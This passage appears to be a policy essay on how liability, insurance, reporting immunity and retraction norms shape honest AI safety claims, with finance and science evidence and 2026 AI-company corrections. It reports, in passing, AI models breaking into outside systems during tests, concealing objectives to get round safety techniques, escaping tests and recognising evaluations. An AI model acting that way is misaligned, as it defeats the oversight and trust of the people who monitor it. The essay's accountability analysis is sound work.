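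The first two rows adjust for differences in the companies' finances. The increase in false warnings is about 14 percentage points for a typical bond. The smaller price falls suggest that investors learned less from each downgrade, as they would if they thought agencies were downgrading to protect themselves. Bond prices reacted to upgrades about as much as before.

All these effects were larger in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced little competition from Fitch, the third large agency. The odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in those industries. Dimitrov and colleagues think the two agencies guarded their reputations more closely there because they had more future business at stake.

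The results depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. Average ratings rose and false warnings became less common after the act, because the economy was recovering. But Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that ratings were lower than the companies' improved finances justified.

Their measure of a false warning is also harsh. A bond with a 4% chance of defaulting within a year may deserve a junk rating, but that rating will count as a false warning 96% of the time. And no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so extra caution could add false warnings but could not reduce missed defaults. The sample excluded the mortgage products that had prompted the reform, as well as financial companies such as Lehman Brothers, which had an investment-grade rating until it collapsed.

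Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, which examined 1,180 rating events between 2003 and 2014. After the act, downgrades of simple companies' bonds moved prices by about 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points more than before the financial crisis. The price response to downgrades of complex companies, such as banks or firms with many lines of business, did not change significantly.

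The choice of starting point may explain part of the disagreement. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that prices reacted most strongly during the crisis itself, which Dimitrov and colleagues included in their "before" period. The difference between simple and complex bonds also fits the idea that people check more carefully only when checking is easy enough. Judging whether an advanced AI model might resist human control is probably harder than rating even a complicated bank, so an evaluator facing similar penalties might issue more warnings without learning much more.

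Another part of the act made the agencies liable as experts for ratings that companies quoted in their offering documents, so the agencies refused to let companies quote them. The market for bonds backed by bundles of loans froze, and the SEC suspended its requirement that offering documents for those bonds disclose ratings. An AI evaluator asked to put its name in a prospectus could refuse for the same reason.

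Excessive warnings can also hurt the companies they describe. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the act than similar companies with no rating. Arthur and Rabarison attribute this to the fear of a further downgrade.

### Companies that say more when investors can sue

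Liability doesn't always make people say less. In 1999 a federal appeals court covering California and eight other western states unexpectedly made it harder for investors to sue companies for fraud. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) summarises a study in which Joel Houston and three colleagues compared 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies elsewhere.

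The two groups had been about equally likely to publish earnings forecasts. After the ruling, companies in the western states became about 6% less likely to publish one in a given year. Three years later they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 for the others. When a Supreme Court decision in 2007 made the rules more uniform, the western companies became more likely to publish forecasts again.

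Investors can sue a company for hiding bad news as well as for making false statements, so publishing a forecast can help protect it. An AI company that faced lawsuits only over false statements would have less reason to speak. Houston and colleagues also counted forecasts but didn't test whether they became more accurate. A company that publishes more forecasts may still be slanting them.

The threat of lawsuits seems to improve warnings too. A 1995 US law protects many forward-looking statements by public companies if meaningful warnings accompany them. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared companies at high and low risk of being sued between 1996 and 2010. Those at high risk wrote more about what could go wrong, changed the text more from year to year and used more readable language. When these warnings were still voluntary, the ones from companies at high risk of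 being sued were also more informative about how risky the company's shares would turn out to be.

In 2005 the SEC made such warnings compulsory for most public companies. Companies at low risk of lawsuits then wrote fuller and more readable warnings, and Nelson and Pritchard found that the gap between them and high-risk companies narrowed. Compulsory warnings may also have made companies more willing to talk about the future. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) reports that its researchers found that companies new to listing their risks began to publish more forward-looking statements, because managers felt safer from lawsuits.

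Under official guidance, companies should keep their risk warnings concise and specific, but judges and regulators often reward the opposite. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), which draws on more than 500 court opinions, found that judges were less likely to fault warnings that were longer and less specific. The SEC was less likely to query warnings that resembled those of other companies in the industry. One judge who dismissed a case against Motorola noted with approval that its warnings ran to more than eight pages.

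### Anthropic's 69,800 words

The length of a company's risk warnings is a poor measure of their candour. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the prospectus in Anthropic's October 2026 filing contains about 69,800 words of risk factors, the section that tells investors what could go wrong. That section fills more than 90 pages. When Meta went public, its risk factors ran to 15,600 words. But the next longest section in the comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no comparable danger to disclose.

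The risk factors are more unusual for their content than for their length. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. As a result, it might become less able to measure whether they were behaving as intended.

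*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an investment strategist who praised US rules for making companies set out their risks very clearly. A company selling shares is liable for leaving out important facts, but a warning can also mislead. *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (2024) explains that some courts read a warning that something might happen as implying that it hasn't happened yet.

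Anthropic's wording fits that legal advice. It told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Without good legal advice, a company might have written only that someone could circumvent them. Still, Anthropic had reported the break-ins in July, months before it published a prospectus, so the law doesn't fully explain why it disclosed them.

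The opposing view is that a company that warns about every risk doesn't show investors which risks are more likely. The statement about existential risk gives no probability, so an investor can't tell whether Anthropic thinks human extinction is more or less likely than losing a large customer. Anthropic wrote only that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about such risks, and that would be true whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in two. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put his own estimate between 10% and 25%, which is far more informative to an investor.

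The warnings also don't commit Anthropic to do anything. It told investors that its models might improve faster than it could develop safety measures, but it didn't promise to stop if that happened. If it does happen, investors will find it harder to claim they weren't told. The 1995 law doesn't protect statements made in an initial public offering, but judges have developed a similar defence for companies that gave adequate warnings. A good warning can therefore reduce a company's incentive to fix the problem it describes.

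People who don't own shares get even less from the warnings. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. He proposes a separate public risk statement and would like it to draw on a register of AI harms that he runs, so he has an interest in the idea.

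The warnings don't seem to have cost Anthropic much. Its shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). They might have risen further without the warnings, but another company watching the sale would be unlikely to conclude that warning of extinction deters investors.

Both views seem right about different parts of the document. An investor can learn something from the admission that models broke into real systems, because it describes an event that Anthropic could have been caught hiding, but very little from a sentence about what AI "could" do. Paul Atkins, as chair of the SEC, suggested moving general risks into a shared list outside companies' reports, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*. That could make the specific admissions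 easier to find, but it might also let AI companies refer to the list instead of discussing the risk of extinction in their own reports.

### Advice to use plainer words

Outside share offerings, companies can often choose whether to be specific. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, recommend "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements because a court is less likely to measure such language against an official definition. They draw this lesson from the Cruise case, in which investors could sue over "Level 4" but not over "fully driverless". They also warn that words such as "all", "every" and "fully" can turn a general message into a testable claim.

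Replacing technical safety claims with plain language can leave readers with less information, even though plain language usually helps them. An outsider could compare "We rated this model below our critical level for cyberattacks" with the company's own tests, while "We work hard to keep our models secure" is easier to understand but almost impossible to disprove. A company that switches to the second kind of statement may never lie, but its customers lose the claims that would have let them compare it with its rivals.

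Some of the same advice does make claims truer. A company that screens most conversations should stop saying it screens all of them. Pao and colleagues also recommend that companies document the factual basis for each claim about AI before making it, which would force somebody to check the claim. A company that followed this advice and kept its technical terms would spend more on checking and accept more legal risk than one that chose vaguer words.

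### Does California's rule discourage talk of catastrophe?

After California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a reader on an AI safety forum argued that its ban on false statements gave companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since an executive who says nothing about it in an interview can't make a false statement. The reader thought the danger was greatest when an honest statement would contradict accepted opinion, because a court might think it false.

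Another participant replied that the act also requires large developers to publish details of how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. If a company has to publish these details, a penalty for lying should make them more accurate. The first reader accepted that the act as a whole might do good, but pointed out that it doesn't require anyone to discuss catastrophe on a podcast or in a blog post, where the incentive to stay silent remains.

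Evidence from finance gives some support to the reply. Companies with little fear of lawsuits wrote better warnings once the SEC required them. But a duty to publish doesn't determine how specific the publication must be, and a developer can meet much of that duty with ratings such as "low".

SB 53 also differs from the Dodd-Frank Act in that it bans exaggerating a risk as well as playing it down, so in principle a developer can't protect itself by calling everything dangerous. But an attorney general is much more likely to sue a company that hid a danger than one that overstated it, so warnings will probably remain safer for developers than reassurance.

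The ban has not stopped executives from talking about catastrophe. Ortutay reports that in September 2026, with the act in force, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could seize control of the whole internet. But he was talking about AI in general, while the ban covers what a developer says about its own models and how it manages their risks. An executive who wants to be frank and legally safe has a reason to talk about the industry's future and say little about the model on sale. Equity creates the same incentive, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the ban or equity was responsible.

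### Paying insurers to estimate the risk

An insurer has a more balanced stake than a rating agency. It loses money on claims if it underestimates a risk and charges too little, and it can lose customers to cheaper competitors if it overestimates the risk. These incentives resemble a scoring rule that penalises errors in both directions, although the insurer's price also includes its costs and a profit.

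Insurers can also improve safety by inspecting what they cover. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine its customers' boilers because explosions cost it money. Customers also have a reason to tell their insurer the truth, since it can often refuse to pay if it discovers a serious lie in their application. An AI developer might therefore describe its safeguards more accurately to its insurer than to the public, but the public wouldn't see that description unless a law required its release.

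Boiler explosions were common enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for them to pay for. Suppose an AI developer is insured for up to $1 billion. Each year there is a 2% chance of an accident costing $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year for accidents and, because of the cap, only $1 million for catastrophes. If the developer doubles the chance of catastrophe, a fair premium rises from $21 million to $22 million, while the expected harm to everyone rises by $1 billion a year.

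Even if the insurer priced this policy perfectly, the policy would give the developer almost no reason to prevent the catastrophe. The insurer would also have little reason to find out whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% or 0.2%. Raising the policy's limit helps only up to the amount the insurer can pay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

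Insurers may also refuse to cover risks they can't estimate. In late 2025 some US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. The public can infer from a refusal that an insurer is worried or uncertain, but not how large it thinks the risk is. If the law made cover compulsory, a refusal would stop the developer from operating, so a few cautious insurers could decide which models got built.

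### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make developers pay for catastrophes before they occur. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the judgment-proof problem, which arises because most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. In an essay for Noema, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer.

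His solution is to add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. Suppose each year carries a 1% chance of an accident that a developer can pay for, and a 0.01% chance of a related catastrophe that kills a million people. If each death is valued at $10 million, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so its expected cost is $1 billion a year. A court could charge the developer the same amount on average by adding $100 billion to the damages for the smaller accident.

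In general, if the yearly chance of the accident is a, the chance of the catastrophe is c and its cost is H, the extra damages should be

cH/a.

This example simplifies the idea and uses invented numbers. Weil explains in his own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that the idea would require large changes in the law. US courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have no precedent for basing them on harm that could have happened but didn't. He would also make developers strictly liable for some AI harms, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

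The formula stops working when small accidents aren't much more likely than catastrophes. If the accident in the example were only twice as likely as the catastrophe, the extra damages would have to be $5 trillion, more than three times what Anthropic was worth at its listing, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. Weil accepts that his scheme wouldn't work well if developers expected few warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger.

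A developer could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk. For example, it might train a model never to break into small companies' systems, while leaving it just as likely to attack a power grid. If the court kept the extra damages at $100 billion, halving the number of accidents would halve the developer's expected bill, even though the public was no safer from a catastrophe. Weil therefore wants the damages to depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

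His proposal is about harm rather than statements, but it could strongly affect what developers say. A court would need an estimate of c, and the developer's own risk report would be an obvious source. In the example, each extra hundredth of a percentage point in that estimate adds $100 billion to the damages. Anthropic already warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti. Under Weil's scheme, a developer would have a much stronger reason to publish a low estimate or none, so courts would need estimates from people with no stake in the company.

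### Reports that pilots can file without a fine

Aviation encourages people to report near misses by limiting the penalties. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crew.

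The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a confidential reporting system the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the system in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

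The pilot gets this protection for reporting, however alarming the report is, so she has little reason to play the danger down. Because the scheme doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay, it can also reveal dangers too large for liability or insurance to handle, as long as smaller incidents happen first. But because reports are voluntary, their number doesn't reliably measure how often incidents happen.

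The threat of liability gives AI developers less reason to be open. California and New York require them to report serious incidents, but a developer that reports one can still be sued over it. In the complaint against OpenAI, for example, the California attorney general uses the company's admission that it repeatedly lost control of its agents. Other developers may respond by looking less hard for such incidents or by defining them more narrowly.

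A scheme like aviation's could protect developers that promptly report incidents in which nobody was hurt. It needn't conflict with Weil's proposal, which applies only when there is a victim who can sue. But immunity gives little reason to report to someone who doesn't expect to get caught. Air traffic controllers and radar often record a pilot's mistake, while a developer may be the only one who knows that its model escaped from a test. Protecting employees who report would help, because a developer that expected its engineers to report an incident would have a reason to report it first.

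## Does having to retract a claim make people more careful, or less willing to admit error?

Whoever makes a safety claim is often the first to learn that it is wrong, and has the most to lose by saying so. The size of the loss depends partly on the kind of change they make.

Suppose a developer reports in January that its filter catches 99% of requests for help with weapons. If the developer later decides that the test was unsound and withdraws the figure, that is a retraction. If it finds an arithmetic mistake and changes the figure to 90%, that is a correction. If it tests the filter again in June and gets 95%, it can publish a dated update and leave the January figure as a record of the earlier test. If it replaces 99% with 90% on its website without telling anyone, that is a silent edit, and people who read the January version will go on relying on a number the developer no longer believes.

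An update is less embarrassing than a correction because it implies that the claim was right when the company made it, which is sometimes true. After expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228, METR re-estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) how long a task AI models can complete. The new estimates could be better even if the old ones were not wrong. Companies can also remind readers of an earlier update in later documents. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes that model's system card, in which Anthropic left its rating of alignment risk unchanged at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Without the second half of that rating, a reader who had missed the earlier update could have thought that the risk had never risen.

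But a company can pass off a correction as an update. Readers can't always tell the difference, as when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026.

### The price of confessing and the price of keeping quiet

The same embarrassment that makes people check a claim before they publish it can make them hide an error afterwards.

Suppose a researcher notices a mistake in a risk estimate she published last year. Admitting it would cost her r dollars in lost standing and lost work. If she says nothing, there is a chance d that somebody else finds the mistake, which would cost her R dollars. She does better by admitting it only if

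r < dR.

Suppose a researcher finds a mistake in a claim she has published. If she stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the mistake will be exposed and she will lose $100,000. Silence therefore costs her $10,000 on average, and she will admit the mistake only if doing so costs less than that. If everyone who retracts loses the full $100,000, admitting the mistake costs ten times as much as staying silent. Raising the penalty to $1 million would make her more careful before publishing, but admitting a mistake afterwards would still cost ten times as much as staying silent.

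Milder penalties for people who admit their errors weaken the incentive to be careful, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a check before publication would cut a researcher's chance of error from 20% to 5%. If she never admits errors, the public hears about 10% of them, and each error costs her $10,000 on average, so the check is worth $1,500 to her. Suppose instead that an admitted error costs her $8,000, and that she later notices half of her errors and admits those. Each error then costs her $9,000 on average, and the check is worth $1,350. Her incentive to check falls by a tenth, while the share of her errors that the public hears about rises to 55%. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out people who would admit errors anyway because they care about the truth.

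### What a retraction costs a scientist

Science has the best data on this, because journals publish their retractions and databases track citations. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) measured how much a single retraction reduces citations to an author's earlier work. It started from 667 retracted papers and compared 45,039 earlier, unretracted papers by the same authors with papers by other people that had almost the same citation pattern until then. After the retraction, the earlier papers drew 6.9% fewer citations a year on average, and 12.5% fewer after five years or more. An author had about 26 earlier papers, so these small losses added up to roughly four-fifths of the loss on the retracted paper itself.

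Citations to authors' earlier papers fell measurably only when somebody else had reported the problem. The retracted paper lost more than 80% of its citations either way. Scientists seem to penalize authors less for errors they report themselves, as the model implies they should. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people may mostly confess to innocent errors, in which case readers may be forgiving the error rather than rewarding the confession. Authors had reported the problem themselves in only 22% of retractions.

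The penalty for a retraction seems to depend on the cause of the error. Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, studied 376 US biomedical scientists who had a paper retracted. Citations to their earlier work fell by about 10% on average. Eminent scientists lost more than ordinary ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but there was no sign of this difference after honest mistakes. Eminent scientists caught in misconduct therefore have an especially strong reason to call it a mistake, and they can do so if the correction notice doesn't explain what went wrong.

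A retraction can harm the wrong members of a team. A later paper from the 2013 study's team found that eminent co-authors of a retracted paper lost few citations to their earlier work, while their less eminent colleagues lost many. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) followed 14,579 authors who each had one retraction. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% had stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Authors in their first few years of publishing were much more likely to stop.

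That 45.9% probably overstates the effect of retraction, because many junior authors publish only once or twice anyway, and some had stopped before the retraction. But when Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the authors with similar scientists who had no retraction, the retracted authors still stopped publishing earlier, and the gap was wider when the retraction attracted more attention online. Retraction didn't end every career, and the authors who kept publishing ended up with more collaborators than their matches.

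This evidence shows how large the punishment is but not how many careless papers it prevents, which is much harder to measure. The case that retraction makes people more careful is therefore mostly theoretical.

### Why researchers keep their doubts to themselves

The Loss-of-Confidence Project asked psychologists to describe a finding they had published but no longer believed because of their own mistakes. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, report that the project's website got about 4,700 page views and overwhelmingly positive comments, but the project received 13 statements.

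They also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, most often because of questionable practices such as trying several analyses and reporting the best one. Only 17% of the cases were on the public record, and authors who did go public mostly did so somewhere that wasn't linked to the original paper. The rest gave these reasons for saying nothing:

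| Reason for not going public | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding hadn't attracted much attention | 46% |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish the doubt | 25% |
| Unsure how best to explain it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

Fear for one's reputation ranks last among the reasons given, which doesn't fit the model above well. People may be reluctant to admit to that fear, even anonymously, and the survey recruited scientists through social media groups and mailing lists, so the sample wasn't representative. But if the answers are roughly right, forgiving people who confess will solve only part of the problem, because most of the authors who stayed silent had a doubt, and their usual options were to retract the paper or do nothing.

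One of the 13 statements shows that admitting an error is easier when the error is definite. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had reported that women preferred more attractive makeup when their testosterone was high. A colleague who wanted to use their public data and code in a workshop noticed a problem with the statistical model. They spent a couple of days checking, found that the key result was no longer statistically significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper. Doubts about whether an AI risk is "low" or "very low" will seldom be so easy to resolve.

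Rohrer and colleagues suggest a separate label for papers that authors withdraw voluntarily, since readers associate retraction with fraud. Rebecca Willén, one of the contributors, would go further and leave flawed papers in place with a statement from the authors about what they did. She worries that retracting papers for common bad practices would discourage honesty and lead readers to assume that every paper without a retraction was free of those practices.

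### Readers who never hear about it

A retraction also has to reach the people who believed the claim. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction reduces a paper's citations to less than half of what they would otherwise have been. But most people who still cite a retracted paper either don't know about the retraction or don't mention it. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) collected 13,252 passages that cited a retracted biomedical paper after the year of its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction.

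Publicity helps make people aware of a retraction. In 2010, *The Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, and about 72% of the paper's citations over the next eight years acknowledged the retraction. For ordinary papers, *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, a review of withdrawn research on AI, lists obstacles to awareness, including notices that are hard to find and databases that don't mark the paper as retracted.

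In January 2018, a German national weekly cited a finding that researchers had already corrected, that Germans with noble-sounding surnames more often become managers. The journalist published a correction within a month, once somebody told her. A news story, a regulator's briefing or a customer's risk assessment can similarly repeat a figure from a system card, and nobody at the developer will know where it has been used.

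### Corrections to AI safety claims in 2026

A journal editor can retract a paper against its authors' wishes. Most AI safety claims appear in companies' own reports, blog posts and interviews, where no editor has that power, so correcting them is usually up to whoever made them.

One of the best-documented corrections is METR's revision of its time horizon estimates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure contained an extra term that made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve puts the 50% success point at a longer task length. When METR removed the term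 on 3 March 2026, recent models' estimated time horizons fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

The error had made the newest models look more capable, and so more worrying, than the data supported. Since METR's donors may prefer alarming results, a correction that made the results less alarming is a good sign that METR is willing to admit error. But this correction was also easy to make, because a 20% change is well within METR's stated uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction.

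METR then looked for other weaknesses. Leaving out tasks with public text would cut the Opus 4.6 figure to about seven hours, and allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths might cut the leading models' time horizons by around 30%, though this estimate is very uncertain. Most of the reasonable alternatives gave shorter time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still provides the original series of estimates alongside the current one, with the code and raw data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the correction among its publications.

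Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it. In the list of changes in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a quotation attributed to the new model came from Claude Opus 4.6. The company also corrected findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of that group's report. The list includes neither the old findings nor the new ones, so readers have to compare the two versions of the system card to learn whether the change was reassuring.

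Three other corrections by Anthropic that year concerned its safeguards or the incidents it had found.

| What changed | How long it took | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Up to a year | Newest models looked more capable |
| Quotation and outside findings in the Mythos Preview system card | One day | No clear direction |
| How much of its monitoring system Anthropic had tried to defeat | Three days | Safeguards looked better tested |
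| Number of break-ins by Claude models | Some time after the first report, on 30 July | Models looked better behaved |
| Gap in a filter for dangerous requests | At least eleven months from the start of the gap | Safeguards looked stronger |

In every case the organisation that made the claim also announced the change, although Anthropic found the fourth break-in only because it was gathering material for METR. These cases are weak evidence of how often AI companies admit errors, because nobody can count the errors they noticed but did not disclose.

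The last three errors all made Anthropic look safer than it was. If each error were equally likely to make it look safer or less safe, all three would make it look safer one time in eight, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias. Two of the errors also have an innocent explanation. An incident that a search misses can only make the count too low, and a filter that nobody knows is off can only make the safeguards look better than they are. Such mistakes lead a company to understate its risk even when it makes them in good faith.

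None of the corrections seems to have done much damage. The filter gap brought critical press coverage and a worse rating from Anthropic itself, but three months later investors bought a record number of its shares.

Outsiders can catch silent edits by saving copies of a document and comparing them. ConductAtlas (2026) used this method and counted 251 changed sentences in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 between 8 and 14 July. Many of the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and the safety findings appeared unchanged. Anthropic had also added a list of changes. The number of edits is a poor guide to their importance, because changing "very low" to "low" in one sentence would matter more than all 251.

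### When a company weakens a promise

Retraction is harder to apply to safety policies because they are promises. A company that drops a promise has no false statement to correct, but people may have relied on the promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to use as its models become more capable. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could pause training if it needed to. In 2025, a critic on an AI safety forum pointed out that later versions had left out this commitment and that Anthropic hadn't included the removal in its list of changes.

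In the first version, Anthropic also promised to define its tests for the next level of danger before it trained models at the current one. It removed this commitment in the October 2024 version. According to the critic, neither the announcement nor the list of changes mentioned the removal, and only a commenter with no connection to Anthropic pointed it out publicly. The next version's list of changes said the company had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, but presented this as a new change, even though the October version had already left it out.

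A third complaint is about timing. Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard in May 2025, a week before releasing the first model that needed it. The standard no longer required Anthropic to protect a model against theft by employees who already had some access to the systems that run it.

Anthropic has said it would revise the policy as it learned what worked. It was open about the biggest change, in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. That may be right, and a company should be able to change its policy for a good reason. But having a good reason for a change doesn't mean the company disclosed it. If the critic's account is accurate, the 2024 change was a silent edit even if the new policy was better.

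The critic could at least find the missing sentences by comparing versions, but spoken assurances leave no text to compare. Two early investors reportedly believed, after conversations with Anthropic's leadership, that the company had committed not to push the limits of what AI can do. When it later released models that did, some employees said that this had been a general strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment. No document exists that could settle who was right, and the company has no published statement to correct.

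### What a correction system needs

Every safety document should have a version number, a date and a list of changes, and old versions should stay online. For each change, the list should show the old wording beside the new, whether the change is a correction or an update, and whether it makes the system look safer or more dangerous. METR already does much of this for its time horizons. The same list would work for policies, with one more entry for promises the company has withdrawn.

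Somebody also has to be responsible for the document, because a risk report may have a dozen contributors and each can assume that another will deal with a problem. This should be a named person outside both the team that wrote the claim and the team that wants to release the model, with the authority to publish a notice without asking either. She should be senior enough that a correction doesn't end her career, given what happens to junior authors in science.

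Most of the scientists in the survey kept quiet because they were waiting for certainty, so a time limit should start when someone first raises a serious doubt. The claim's owner could have 15 days to publish a short notice that the claim is under review, the same time California allows for reporting a serious incident. She could then have 90 days to confirm, correct or withdraw it. Anyone who isn't sure enough to ask for a retraction could ask for a review notice instead.

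Narrowing a claim will often be better than retracting it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit for cases where a model may have recognised that it was being tested. The audit produces a restricted claim instead of a score. They cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. A developer that learns after publishing that its model may have recognised the tests can keep the claim that the model behaved well in them and drop the claim that it behaves equally well in use.

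A developer should send the notice directly to people who relied on the claim. It knows its large customers, its regulators and any evaluator that has reviewed the document, so it can write to them. It can't find every journalist who quoted the figure, but it can put the notice at the top of the original page and announce it wherever it announced the claim. An entry in a PDF's list of changes isn't enough if the chief executive made the claim in a television interview.

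A company could adopt all of this and still refuse to correct a particular error. An outside body would need an editor's power to attach a notice that the company can't remove. A law could grant that power, or large customers could insist on it in their contracts. METR can already publish its disagreement, but someone who reads only the company's report won't see it.

Finally, an error that the author reports should carry a smaller penalty than one that an outsider finds. The size of the discount depends on how likely outsiders are to find the error. With a 10% chance of discovery, the researcher in the earlier example would confess only if it cost her less than a tenth of the full penalty. If audits raised the chance to 50%, an admitted error could cost $40,000 and she would still be better off confessing. The check before publication would then be worth $6,750 to her instead of $1,350,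 and the public would hear about 75% of her errors. Outside audits therefore allow stricter penalties for carelessness without leading researchers to hide their errors. The discount should end once an outsider raises the problem, and it shouldn't cover a claim that its author knew was false when she made it.
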